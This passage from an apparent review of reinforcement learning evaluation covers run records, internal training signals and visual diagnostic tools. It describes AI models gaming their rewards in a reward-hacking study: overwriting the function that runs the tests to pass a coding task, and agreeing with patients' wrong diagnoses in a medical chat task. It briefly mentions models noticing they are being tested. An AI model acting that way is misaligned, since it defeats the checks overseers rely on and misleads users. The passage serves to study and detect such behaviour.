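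The study mostly adds to the advice from Agarwal and colleagues. The IQM with its interval is suited to comparing algorithms over many tasks, while the percentile gap is suited to judging how far one can rely on a single new agent. Performance profiles can also show the spread, but 59 tasks would require 59 profiles for each algorithm. Both the gap and the highlighted curves are less accurate with few runs. With eight runs, the 5th and 95th percentiles are little more than estimates from the worst and best runs. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that the cost of training large language models limits the use of their method on those models. With so few runs, a developer can publish every curve.

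### Open RL Benchmark

An outsider who has the raw data can choose the axis, smoothing and statistics themselves, but researchers rarely publish that data. Huang and colleagues found that many software libraries offered only summary tables or finished charts. Dopamine, one of the better ones, provided trained agents and the raw scores for individual seeds.

Open RL Benchmark is their attempt to fill the gap. It is a public collection of run records that anybody can download or add to, and in 2024 it contained nearly 25,000 runs with a total length of 72,000 hours, or about three hours per run. Most of the tasks are games and simulated robots. The records contain four groups of measurements:

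- general training results, such as the return and the length of episodes;
- internal signals of the learning method, such as the error in its value estimates or the randomness of its policy;
- settings that change during training, such as the learning rate or the amount of exploration;
- the state of the computer, such as its memory use, power consumption and temperature.

Each measurement has a step count and a time, so a reader can redraw any curve against hours instead of steps. Huang and colleagues describe how this mattered for Cleanba, a system for training on several machines at once. Its developers wanted to show that it learned as much per step as older software and took less time. They could find only smoothed curves for the older software, with no raw data, on a set of games that didn't quite match the standard 57. They had to repeat the experiments, and then added the new records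 to the collection.

The records also include the complete settings, the exact version of every software package and the random seed. For runs from CleanRL, one of the libraries in the collection, a single command writes out the steps for repeating a run: create a clean software environment, install the recorded packages, download the original script and start it with the same settings and seed. In one demonstration, researchers took existing PPO runs, changed only how the algorithm calculated the targets for its value estimates, and trained three new runs per task. The change made PPO worse on Atari games and made little difference on the other tasks. Three runs are few by the standards of Agarwal and colleagues, but the researchers knew they had changed nothing else.

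Repeating the same training steps doesn't guarantee the same agent. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER 100 times per game on Atari 100k, then repeated the runs with the same seeds. The scores of matching runs were only weakly correlated, because some calculations on graphics processors vary slightly from one execution to the next. A repeated run is often another sample from the same algorithm, so a different result does not prove that the original report was dishonest. For the same reason, a developer who loses the agent that scored 40 may not be able to train it again.

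The collection has practical problems. Different libraries use different names for the same measurement and test their agents in different ways, and the runs have no version history.

### Open records from language models

Few outsiders can afford to repeat the training of a large language model even once, so they depend much more on what the developer publishes. *BODHI* (2026), a study of how training changes the variety of a model's reasoning, notes that popular vendors do not release checkpoints from post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on text, such as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The study therefore trained most of its checkpoints itself and released them.

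The main exception is the Olmo series from the Allen Institute for AI. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) argues that final weights alone are not enough for many kinds of research, and follows earlier open projects in also releasing the training data and code. For the next generation, the project team's Interconnects post, *Olmo 3*, lists training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), also describes models made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, on maths, code, instruction following, general chat and a mixture of the four. Earlier open work of this kind mostly started from models whose training data was secret, so outsiders could not tell how much that data had influenced the results. The Olmo team removed overlaps between the reinforcement learning data and the data used in earlier training.

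*Apertus 1.5* (2026) similarly releases models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters trained with reinforcement learning. The project stores major intermediate checkpoints as separate branches alongside the final models, and gives each stage of post-training its own repository. Users must accept a usage policy before downloading the weights. The project also publishes its training and evaluation code and much of its post-training data.

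Outsiders have used such checkpoints in several ways. The simplest is to give every checkpoint the same test, as *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* did with 13 points from the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo-3-7B-Think. The study's first two checkpoints are 25 steps apart and its last two are 325 steps apart, so it could date an early change much more precisely than a late one. The evaluators' settings also affect the results. This study limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which may have been too few for a model that reasons at length to finish.

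*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did something similar for robots. For models that turn images and instructions into movements, it compared published checkpoints from after reinforcement learning with the versions from before. Some of the later checkpoints are labeled with the exact training step, such as 400 or 500.

Other researchers continue training from a published checkpoint. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took 37 checkpoints from the initial and middle stages of training OLMo 2 and briefly trained each one with reinforcement learning on school maths problems, using random rewards. Because the rewards did not depend on whether the answers were correct, any improvement had to come largely from what the model could already do. The study reports the result for every seed. Such experiments can reveal abilities that an ordinary test of the checkpoint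 would miss, but they require the weights.

An open recipe also lets outsiders produce checkpoints that the developer did not publish. In cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a group repeated the first 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning for a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, with the original data in the original order, and published a checkpoint every 25 steps. The group wanted to see when the model's answers first mention being tested. This was fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, but the same approach could work for any training stage that has a complete public recipe and is affordable to repeat.

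Published weights are not always enough to check a published score. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examined 18 releases of language models trained with reinforcement learning or for reasoning, to find how much of their improvement on multiple-choice questions outside the training subject came only from answer format. Training often teaches a model to put its final answer in a box. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right both before and after training, but boxes only 40 of the right answers before training and all 60 after. A scorer that accepts only boxed answers would report a rise from 40 to 60, while one that finds the answer anywhere in the text would report no change.

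For some models, the study found no gain in the outputs it generated, although the developers had published one. The published figures could still be right, because the developers may have used different prompts or settings. To find out how much of such a gain comes only from format, outsiders would need answers generated with the developer's prompt and settings.

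## Internal signals recorded during training

When a learning curve goes flat, developers usually turn to the agent's internal signals, the quantities that a training program computes from inside the agent or its learning rule. The PPO records collected by Huang and colleagues, for example, contain the value loss, the entropy of the policy and an approximate KL divergence alongside the return. These signals can help answer questions that a learning curve leaves open, such as what is still changing in the agent. But the same change in any of them can have a good or a bad cause, and an outside evaluator who gets only the log often cannot tell which.

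### TD error, value loss and explained variance

The mean absolute TD error is the average size of δ over a batch of moves. A falling average suggests that the value estimates are becoming accurate. But the error can stay large when nothing is left to learn, as in the corridor with the random exit, and it can be small when the values are badly wrong. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent overestimates every value by 100. The fresh estimate, r + γ V(next state), is then 99 too high and the old one is 100 too high, so the TD error is only −1.

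*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) compares an agent that overestimates values with one whose estimates are off by 1 in random directions. Both have an average TD error of about 1, although the overestimating agent's values are a hundred times further from the truth. The researchers also trained value networks on a million recorded moves with several methods. The method that minimised TD error directly achieved the lowest TD error, but a method with a higher TD error produced more accurate values. Multiplying every reward by ten also makes TD errors ten times larger. TD error is therefore of little use for ranking algorithms.

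Many agents, including those that use PPO, have a separate network called the critic that estimates values. The value loss is usually the average squared difference between the critic's estimate and a target. According to the documentation of Stable-Baselines3, a software library for reinforcement learning, the target can be the observed return or a blend of observed rewards and later estimates. Value losses computed against different targets are not comparable.

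The value loss often rises because the agent is improving, whereas in most machine learning a falling loss is a good sign. If an agent never reaches the exit, all its returns are 0, the critic predicts 0 and the loss is 0. Once it reaches the exit in half of its episodes, with a return of 1 each time, the best prediction from the start is 0.5 and the loss there is 0.25. When it always succeeds, the loss can fall back to 0, so the loss alone does not show whether an agent always fails or always succeeds. A loss that explodes is more informative, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists wrongly calculated returns, missing end-of-episode markers and a high learning rate as possible causes.

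Even when an agent performs well, its critic may estimate the value of individual situations poorly. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes "value flattening", in which the critic gives similar values to every position in a language model's answer. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem when it starts writing, but only 10% after a wrong step halfway. A good critic's estimate would drop at that step. But the critic trains on the final result, which is the same number for every token in the answer, so training favours similar values throughout. The study checks a critic by restarting the model several times from the same half-written answer and counting how often it succeeds.

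Explained variance compares the critic's errors with the spread of the returns:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

Here G is the observed return, V is the critic's prediction and Var is the variance. Suppose four episodes return 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the critic predicts 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Var(G) is 0.25 and Var(G − V) is 0.04, so the explained variance is 0.84. A value of 0 means the critic does no better than a constant guess. The formula ignores constant errors, so predictions of 10.2, 10.2, 10.8 and 10.8 would also score 0.84.

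Explained variance can also be misleading once an agent is reliable. If the returns are 0.99, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.01, and the predictions are 1.02, 1.02, 0.98 and 0.98, no prediction is off by more than 0.03, but the explained variance is −4. For a related reason, *Moments Matter* (2026) recommends comparing the spread of the critic's predictions with the spread of the actual returns. If the predictions barely vary while the returns fluctuate widely, the policy's updates may be based on misleading predictions.

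Explained variance has no units, so it is easier to compare than the value loss, and some evidence links it to performance. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained two language models to use tools and tested their critics on held-out attempts every 50 steps. The larger model overtook a baseline at about step 100 and the smaller one at about step 150, both when explained variance first passed 0.60. Two models are too few to establish a threshold. The method also relies unusually heavily on its critic, because it calculates credit from the difference between two of the critic's predictions. *Le Critique* (2026) gave the critic privileged information and found that explained variance rose in every environment. It rose most on Sudoku, where the reward also improved most.

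### Policy entropy and what a fall can mean

Policy entropy measures how widely an agent spreads its choices. In one situation it is

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of an action and the sum runs over all actions. With four equally likely actions, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.17.

This fall can occur either because an agent has mastered the situation or because it committed to an action too early. Suppose the cleaning robot stands just below a dirty patch but moves right 97% of the time, because it learned early that this leads to another patch and then the exit. It gets a return of 1.5, its critic correctly predicts 1.5, and its TD errors are close to zero. A robot that has mastered the grid would have a similar log except for a return of 2.0, which would help an evaluator tell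 the two apart only if the evaluator knew that 2.0 was possible.

The second signal to ask for is the return after each alternative move. An evaluator with the checkpoint and the simulator can put the robot in that cell, force one of the four moves, let the robot continue on its own, and repeat this many times for each move. If moving up gives 2.0 and moving right gives 1.5, the robot committed too early. If no alternative does better than the usual move, mastery is more likely. The test can still miss a move that increases the return only when the robot follows it with other moves it has not learned.

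Raw entropy depends on the number of available actions. *RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024), a tool for inspecting training, therefore divides it by its maximum and subtracts the result from 1 to get "action confidence". This is 0 for the uniform policy above and 0.88 for the concentrated one. Kalra, Singh and Jose argue that confidence approaches 1 as a well-behaved algorithm converges, but the cleaning robot is a counterexample. For agents that store ratings, RLInspect makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its rating. One move from the exit, the best move has a correct rating of 1.0, and a move that adds a two-move detour has a rating of 0.95², or about 0.90. This gives probabilities of 27% for the best move and 24% for each of the others, so confidence is below 0.001, even though the robot has nothing left to learn there and takes the best move 92.5% of the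 time.

### KL divergence and gradient norm

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between successive policies measures how far an update has moved the agent's choices:

KL = Σ p_old ln(p_old / p_new)

If an update changes the probabilities of four actions from 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.90, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01, the divergence is about 0.05 nats. The most probable action can change with a much smaller divergence. If the probabilities go from 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 to 0.25, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24, the second action becomes the most probable, but the divergence is only 0.0004 nats.

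Kalra and colleagues expect the divergence between successive policies to reach zero as training converges. (They use a related measure that cannot exceed 0.69.) But a value near zero doesn't show that an agent has finished learning, because reducing the learning rate to zero produces a divergence of zero for any agent. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a sudden jump can mean that the learning rate is too high or that the program has reused the same data too often. PPO limits how far an update can move the policy, so comparing its divergence with another algorithm's reveals little about which agent is closer to finishing.

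The gradient lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights. Its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. A norm near zero can mean that the agent has little left to learn or that it can no longer respond to its errors, and the loss helps distinguish the two. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had an agent called Rainbow return repeatedly to the same Atari games. On *Alien*, the gradients shrank with each visit even though the loss stayed large. A large norm can also be pure noise. If one batch of data gives a gradient of +1 for a weight and the next gives −1, the norm is 1 both times, but the two updates cancel out.

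Signals are easier to interpret together. When Kalra and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart, its action confidence fell and its policy divergence rose from about episode 650. The gradients almost vanished in episodes 666 to 672, and the rewards became more volatile over roughly the same period. Comparing these changes helps to establish when the problem occurred, although a single run cannot show which change caused the others.

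### Dormant units and effective rank

A neural network consists of units, each of which outputs a number called its activation. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues score each unit by dividing its average absolute activation by the average for its layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold. If a layer's four units have average absolute activations of 2.2, 1.2, 0.55 and 0.05, the layer's average is 1, so these are also the units' scores. At a threshold of 0.1, 25% of the units are dormant, but at 0.025 none are. Sokar and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.025 and 0.1 in different experiments, so a report of the share of dormant units needs to include the threshold.

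In their Atari agents, the share of dormant units rose throughout training, and dormant units tended to stay dormant. Removing them did not affect the agent's performance, so the problem may not appear on a learning curve. But when the researchers trained a network with many dormant units to imitate a better agent, it did worse than a fresh network. The two networks differed in other ways, so stronger evidence comes from a separate experiment in which resetting the dormant units during training improved performance.

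The share of inactive units is hard to compare across network designs. In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that some units can still learn when their activation is near zero, that normalisation layers rescale activations, and that merging several branches hides what each contributed. On a task with a simulated walking dog, resetting units based on their activations missed many that had stopped learning and reset others that were still learning well. Liu, Wu and colleagues therefore score units by the size of the gradient they receive, again relative to the layer's average. Because the scores are relative, they cannot be used to detect when every gradient in a layer shrinks by the same factor.

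Effective rank is roughly the number of independent ways in which a network's features vary between situations. The features are usually the activations of the last hidden layer. If that layer has 512 units that all rise and fall together, its effective rank is close to 1. Each direction of variation has a strength called its singular value. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) counts how many of the strongest directions are needed to reach 99% of the total strength. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the entropy of the directions' shares of the total strength and raises e to that power. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is 3 by the first formula and 1.18 by the second.

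*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that effective rank and performance fell together. Gulcehre and colleagues tested this link in agents that learned Atari games from recorded data. Among agents trained with the same algorithm and similar settings, those with a higher rank performed better. When the researchers included more models and settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. The rank also collapsed early in training, while the agents were learning simple behaviours and before they earned large returns. An evaluator who saw a collapse at that stage could wrongly conclude that training had failed.

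### Whether the signals predict later learning

In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), networks with more layers had more dormant units, lower effective rank, smaller gradients and lower returns. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found more dormant units and collapsing gradients late in the training of large, fully connected networks. These results link these signals to poor learning, but they don't show that an evaluator could use the signals to tell which of two checkpoints is better.

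*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023), however, examined several proposed explanations of plasticity loss, including feature rank and weight size. For each one, the researchers constructed some learning problems in which it correlated positively with plasticity and others in which it correlated negatively. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) also found that no existing explanation, including shrinking gradients and inactive units, was sufficient in every setting it tested.

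Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to collect jewels in mazes over ten rounds, changing the mazes or the input pixels between rounds. Larger weights and more dead units (units that never activate) were each associated with a greater loss of reward. Gradient size on its own was not, although an earlier study of agents that learn from older policies' data had found it predictive. When Juliani and Ash combined five signals in one model, dead units no longer predicted reward on the training mazes, but they were the only signal that still predicted it on new ones. They measured the signals and rewards at the end of the same experiment, so the results show correlation but don't test whether the signals can forecast later reward.

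Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test. They saved many checkpoints from networks that had learned a long series of tasks, trained each one briefly on a new task and measured how much its error fell. They then checked how often each signal correctly ranked two checkpoints by their improvement after one training step:

| Signal | Slowly changing regression task | Images with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
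| Effective rank | 70% | 86% |
| Share of active units | 67% | 35% |
| Gradient strength × reliability | 99% | 91% |

A coin toss would get 50%, but the 35% does not necessarily mean that more active units make a network worse, because the calculation counts a tie as an error. Wang and colleagues proposed the last signal, which combines the size of the gradient relative to the loss with the agreement between batches of data. Unlike the other two, it uses the correct answers for the new task. The researchers also constructed a network whose effective rank is nearly as high as possible (98 with 100 inputs) but which cannot learn a particular task, because the task depends only on distinctions missing from the network's features.

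These were small supervised networks, so the percentages may not carry over to reinforcement learning. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) found a similar problem in agents trained to reach goals using recorded data. One method often succeeded despite poor scores on the diagnostics, while another scored well on them and often failed.

| Signal | False conclusion it invites | Check it against | Comparable across algorithms? | Does it predict later performance? |
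|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute TD error | Small errors mean accurate values | Returns from fresh rollouts | No, it depends on reward scale and discounting | Poor guide even to current value accuracy |
| Value loss | A rising loss means a worse agent | Average and spread of the returns | No, targets and reward scales differ | Little evidence |
| Explained variance | A negative value means a useless critic | Actual size of the errors | Partly, on the same task | Some evidence in language models |
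| Policy entropy | Low entropy means mastery | Returns after forced alternatives | Only with the same actions and calculation | Not by itself |
| KL between successive policies | Near zero means learning is finished | Learning rate and limits on updates | No | Little evidence |
| Gradient norm | Near zero means nothing is left to learn | Loss | No | Mixed evidence |
| Share of dormant units | A low share means the agent can still learn | Brief training on a new task | Not across network designs | Mixed evidence |
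| Effective rank | A falling rank means failing training | Return, and brief training on a new task | Only with similar networks and the same formula | Sometimes, among similar agents |

### Entropy collapse and repeated attempts in language models

A language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens, so its maximum entropy per token is about 11.5 nats, compared with 1.39 for the robot. Developers can also calculate entropy over whole answers, as in the formula in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), but the results are not comparable with per-token entropy.

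Entropy collapse is a large fall in a model's entropy to a very low level during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with a more severe collapse were less well calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. The study attributes the collapse mainly to training that raises the probabilities of tokens in answers scoring above the group average. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it to a narrower group, the tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high probability. When these tokens were left out of training, entropy rose instead of steadily declining in all three models tested.

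Developers have found entropy collapse hard to prevent. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes work finding that sampling answers more randomly only delays it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports that a fixed entropy bonus is not enough either.

To find out whether low entropy reflects mastery or a narrower range of solutions, an evaluator can compare success on a single attempt with success on many. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems in 10% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@32 is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. After training, it always solves 40 of the problems and never solves the other 60, so its pass@1 has risen to 40% while its pass@32 has fallen to 40%. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*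 (2025) plots entropy and pass@32 together during training, which would reveal such a drop. However, pass@32 is nearly meaningless for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options gets at least one right answer in 32 attempts 99.99% of the time.

### Distance from the starting model and answer length

Many developers also measure the KL divergence between the current model and the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and some subtract a multiple of it from the reward. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* cites an argument that this penalty stabilises learning and reduces overfitting to misleading rewards.

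The total divergence grows with the length of the answer. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, so a typical answer from the trained model is about 22,000 times more likely under that model than under the starting one. A developer therefore has to report whether the figure is per token or per answer. A large divergence may reflect a harmless change. If the starting model opens 1% of its answers with a certain phrase and the trained model opens all of them that way, that alone adds 4.6 nats. But if a harmful behaviour becomes ten times as common, rising from 0.1% to 1% of answers, and nothing else changes, the divergence is only 0.014 nats.

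Answer length is the easiest of these signals to understand, but it is ambiguous. Longer answers may contain more checking or more padding. Shorter answers may mean the model has become more efficient or has stopped checking its work. An evaluator can compare accuracy at several fixed length limits. The share of answers cut off by the limit also matters, because a correct solution that is cut off before its final line may count as wrong.

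### Training reward against an independent score

The basic numerical sign of reward hacking is a growing gap between the training reward and an independent score for the same task. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built three training environments with known loopholes and defined a separate performance score for each. In the coding environment, the model gets a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests, but it can also overwrite the function that runs them. The post-training performance score comes from tests with this loophole closed.

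Suppose that before training, 12 of 100 answers solve their problem and none overwrite the tests. After training, 10 answers solve the problem and another 80 overwrite the tests. The pass rate used for reward has risen from 12% to 90%, but the pass rate on an independent check has fallen from 12% to 10%, which a chart of the reward alone would not show.

In the medical chat environment, an answer receives a reward of 1.0 if it agrees with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. Half of the patients suggest an incorrect diagnosis, so a model that agreed with every patient would average 0.75. A model that gave the correct answer 70% of the time and received nothing on the rest would average 0.70. The independent score, which measures agreement with the physician, would be 50% for the first model and 70% for the second.

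An earlier form of this problem, called reward over-optimisation, arose with reward models trained on human preferences. A language model could keep increasing the reward model's score while people's ratings levelled off or fell, because it had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Rewards from automatic tests avoid those mistakes but can have loopholes of their own.

A gap between the reward and the independent test score can have causes other than reward hacking. The test may contain harder problems or reject a correct answer because of its format, so the evaluator should score the same answers both ways where possible and track how the gap changes from the start of training. Reward hacking can also occur without a gap if both scores share a flaw. In the third environment, where the model writes biographies, both the reward and the performance score count the amount of detail,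 so a model can raise both by adding facts. A separate check of whether the facts are true would be more useful.

Reward hacking can appear earlier in some runs than in others, so Wong and colleagues repeated every experiment with ten seeds. Their main criterion classifies a model as reward hacking when answers that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones. A model with 45 correct answers and 40 that overwrite the tests would not be classified as reward hacking, so an evaluator needs both counts at each checkpoint.

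## Visual tools that show how the agent changes

An internal signal is easier to interpret alongside the behaviour that accompanied it. An evaluator who sees the cleaning robot pass a dirty patch without cleaning it is less likely to mistake a fall in its policy entropy for mastery. Several research teams have built visual tools that show internal signals alongside behaviour, but many of these tools explain only the finished policy, not how the agent learned it.

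*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PolicyExplainer, a visual tool that lets users ask why a trained agent chose an action, why it did not choose another, and when it would choose a particular one. It shows the features of the situation that influenced the choice. *DRLViz* (2019) displays the internal memory of a trained agent that plays the shooting game Doom. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) animates the activity inside an agent's network as the agent plays. These tools help show what an agent can do now and, partly, what it has stored. To show what is still changing, a tool must compare the agent at two or more points in training.

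### DQNViz, from 200 epochs to a single move

*DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that rate every available action as the cleaning robot's table does. Its main example is the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A brick is worth 1, 4 or 7 points depending on its row, with the most valuable at the top. The agent has five lives and can move left, move right, launch the ball or do nothing.

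*Method, system, and computer program product for implementing reinforcement learning* (2023), a patent with the same views and results, explains how the tool works. Training lasts 200 epochs, each with 250,000 training steps and 25,000 test steps. The network does not change during the test steps. For each test step, the program stores the screen, the action, the reward, the lives left, two value estimates, whether the action was random and whether the game ended. Over the full training run, it records 5 million steps, far too many for anybody to watch.

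The user starts with charts of the whole training run. Line charts show the average reward, the number of games per epoch, the average value estimate and the loss. Coloured bands show the mix of actions and rewards. In the published example, the mix of rewards in epoch 37 departs from the trend. The user can select that epoch, see how its actions and rewards vary between games, and then open the games.

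Each game appears as a curve of the paddle's position over time, coloured by action, with bars marking rewards, lost lives and random moves. Clicking the curve plays the matching video. In epoch 37, the curves show the paddle jittering left and right or staying put for long stretches. By epoch 38, the mix of rewards had improved again.

The tool can also search for a strategy by its pattern of rewards. Digging a tunnel through the wall produces rewards of 1, 1, 4, 4, 7 and 7, with zeros while the ball travels. Once the ball is through, it bounces along the top and produces at least five 7s in a row. The user writes such a pattern as a search formula, and the program counts how often it appears in each epoch and adds the count as a line on the chart of the entire training. Bouncing became more frequent over time. An outsider can understand that chart without knowing what a TD error is, although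 a sequence of rewards doesn't prove that the agent was aiming for the tunnel.

Seeing the game also prevents a misreading of the agent's value estimate. It rises while the agent digs and falls once the bouncing starts, because the valuable bricks are disappearing. Someone who saw only the falling estimate might think the agent was in trouble during its best play.

Wang, Gou and colleagues used the tool to study exploration. The agent normally made 5% of its test moves at random. According to the patent, when the researchers switched this off, the agent played well for about 1,080 steps, lost a life and then did nothing for about 15,000 steps, with no ball on the screen. The test exposed a situation the agent could not leave by itself, although testing without random moves is often a fairer measure of what an agent can do.

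The researchers then added a random move only when the agent was repeating itself without earning a reward. Their first version looked for loops of up to seven steps and missed one of about 50, in which the ball and paddle kept retracing the same path. A later version caught loops of that length. These are averages over ten tests of 25,000 steps, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

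| Random moves | Number of random moves | Games | Total points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all moves | 1,269 | 16.6 | 4,199 | 253 |
| Only after a detected loop | 503 | 11.4 | 4,899 | 430 |
| 2% of all moves | 492 | 9.9 | 3,781 | 382 |

The loop detector does best on both measures. Of the two fixed rates, 5% earns more in total and 2% earns more per game. A likely reason is that an agent with fewer random moves stays stuck for longer, which uses up steps without ending the game.

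Wang, Gou and colleagues evaluated DQNViz through case studies with deep learning experts. In *ReLVis*, Saldanha and colleagues (2019) criticise DQNViz as specialised to one environment with a few simple actions. The patent also applies the same views to Pong, which has six actions, but states that useful movement patterns may be hard to extract from games with very complicated scenes. ReLVis has a different purpose, which is to help data scientists relate their modelling choices to the strategies agents learn.

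### Vizarel's linked views

A robot's state may be a list of numbers that means nothing to a viewer. *Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020) gives the example of a pendulum, whose state consists of the sine and cosine of its angle and its speed of rotation. The tool plots each number over an episode next to a picture of the pendulum. The user can click on a moment in the plot to see the pendulum, the action and the reward at that moment. If the agent chooses actions by probability, another chart shows how the probabilities change.

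If the reward has several parts, Vizarel can plot them separately. This could expose the cleaning robot that steps on and off one patch of dirt. Its total reward of 3.0 is higher than the 2.0 of a robot that does the job properly, but all of it comes from dirt and none from the exit, while the other robot gets 1.0 from each.

Another view displays the replay buffer, the store of past experiences from which some agents repeatedly learn. Each experience contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state, so the tool reduces it to a point on a two-dimensional map, and the user can hover over the point to read the original. A single tight cluster may mean that the agent keeps learning from similar experiences, but it may also result from the projection, which cannot preserve all the distances between experiences.

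Vizarel shows change within an episode better than change over training. A user can retrieve any logged episode and compare an early one with a late one, but has to choose which episodes to compare. Deshpande and Schneider describe the system as a prototype and report no evaluation. They say a developer can add it to a training program with two lines of code, so recording the data for an outsider would take little work.

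### RLInspect's four modules

RLInspect is easier for a reader to use, because it collects its charts in a single HTML file that opens in a browser. Kalra and colleagues divide the charts among four modules, which cover states, actions, the network and rewards. The action module includes the action confidence and policy divergence discussed earlier. It averages its measurements over a fixed set of states, so the report may not show a new mistake in a state outside that set.

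The state module projects the states onto a two-dimensional map. One pair of maps compares the states in which the agent explored with those in which it followed its policy. Another pair compares the states used in learning updates with those that weren't. In their pole-balancing example, Kalra and colleagues found that the second pair looked alike and took this as a sign of effective training on everything the agent had encountered. But similar maps show only that the updates covered the visited states evenly, not that the agent learned the right response. States the agent never visited appear on neither map.

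The network module plots the weights and gradients over time. The reward module removes outliers, then plots the average reward and its volatility. Removing outliers makes the averages steadier, but it could delete the first sign of reward hacking. If the cleaning robot discovers its dirt loop in one episode out of a hundred, an evaluator should examine that episode's unusual return, but the module may have removed it.

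The same module divides the standard deviation of the rewards by their mean and calls the result the risk-reward ratio. The ratio depends on where the designers set zero on the reward scale. Returns of 9 and 11 have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so the ratio is 0.1. If the designers subtract 9 from every return, the returns become 0 and 2 and the ratio rises to 1, even though the agent's choices can stay the same.

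Kalra and colleagues demonstrated all this on the pole-balancing agent. They did not test whether other people could use the report to diagnose a fault. Because the report is convenient, readers may be more inclined to accept its interpretations.

### REVEAL-IT's graphs of policy updates

Ao and colleagues wanted to explain how separate training tasks contribute to an agent's final ability. Their main test is ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out instructions such as heating an egg. A full job can take more than 30 steps, so the agent practises on smaller tasks, such as finding an object or opening the microwave. REVEAL-IT repeats the following cycle:

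1. It picks a sequence of practice tasks, sometimes at random and otherwise by how much progress it predicts on each.
2. The agent practises a task, and an ordinary learning rule updates its policy.
3. The program tests the new policy and records the progress, meaning the change in expected return.
4. It draws the update as a graph, with the network's units as nodes and its weights as the lines between them. Each line records how much that weight changed.
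5. A second network, the predictor, learns to estimate the progress from the graph.
6. A third network, the explainer, looks for the smallest important part of the graph, meaning the part from which the predictor would still make the same estimate.

Suppose practice on cleaning a patch raises the robot's expected return from 0.5 to 0.7, a progress of 0.2. The update changed five weights, and the predictor uses their graph to estimate progress of 0.15. Training the predictor aims to reduce its squared error, which here is 0.05², or 0.0025. The explainer highlights two of the five changes because they are enough to produce the estimate of 0.15, and without them the estimate drops to 0.02. This shows that the two changes matter to the predictor's estimate, but not that they caused the robot to improve. An evaluator could check that by undoing only those two changes and testing the robot again.

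In the published pictures, thicker lines show larger changes, and red circles mark the units active during tests of the agent. The policy network has four layers of 64 units, with 12,288 weights between the layers, so the pictures show only eight connected units with the largest changes. Ao and colleagues report that, late in training, the heavily updated regions overlapped more with the units active in tests. The agent also used overlapping parts of the network to open the microwave and to take an apple out of it.

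The graphs leave out the critic because it does not choose actions. They would therefore be empty for the corridor with an unchanging return, where the agent's learning changed only its values.

The changing mix of practice tasks is easier to follow. "Put" tasks were the most common at first. "Look", "pick" and "find" tasks then became more frequent, and later gave way to skills such as cleaning and heating. An outsider can read this as a rough timetable of the training if the progress estimates behind it are sound.

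Ao and colleagues report that their method reached a success rate of 80% in ALFWorld, compared with 4% for PPO, 22% for the best vision-language model they tested, and 91% for humans. Replacing their explainer with each of two existing ones lowered the rate to 64% and 52%. But in the published algorithm, the predictor chooses the tasks and the explainer only interprets the graph, so it is unclear how the explainer produced this difference.

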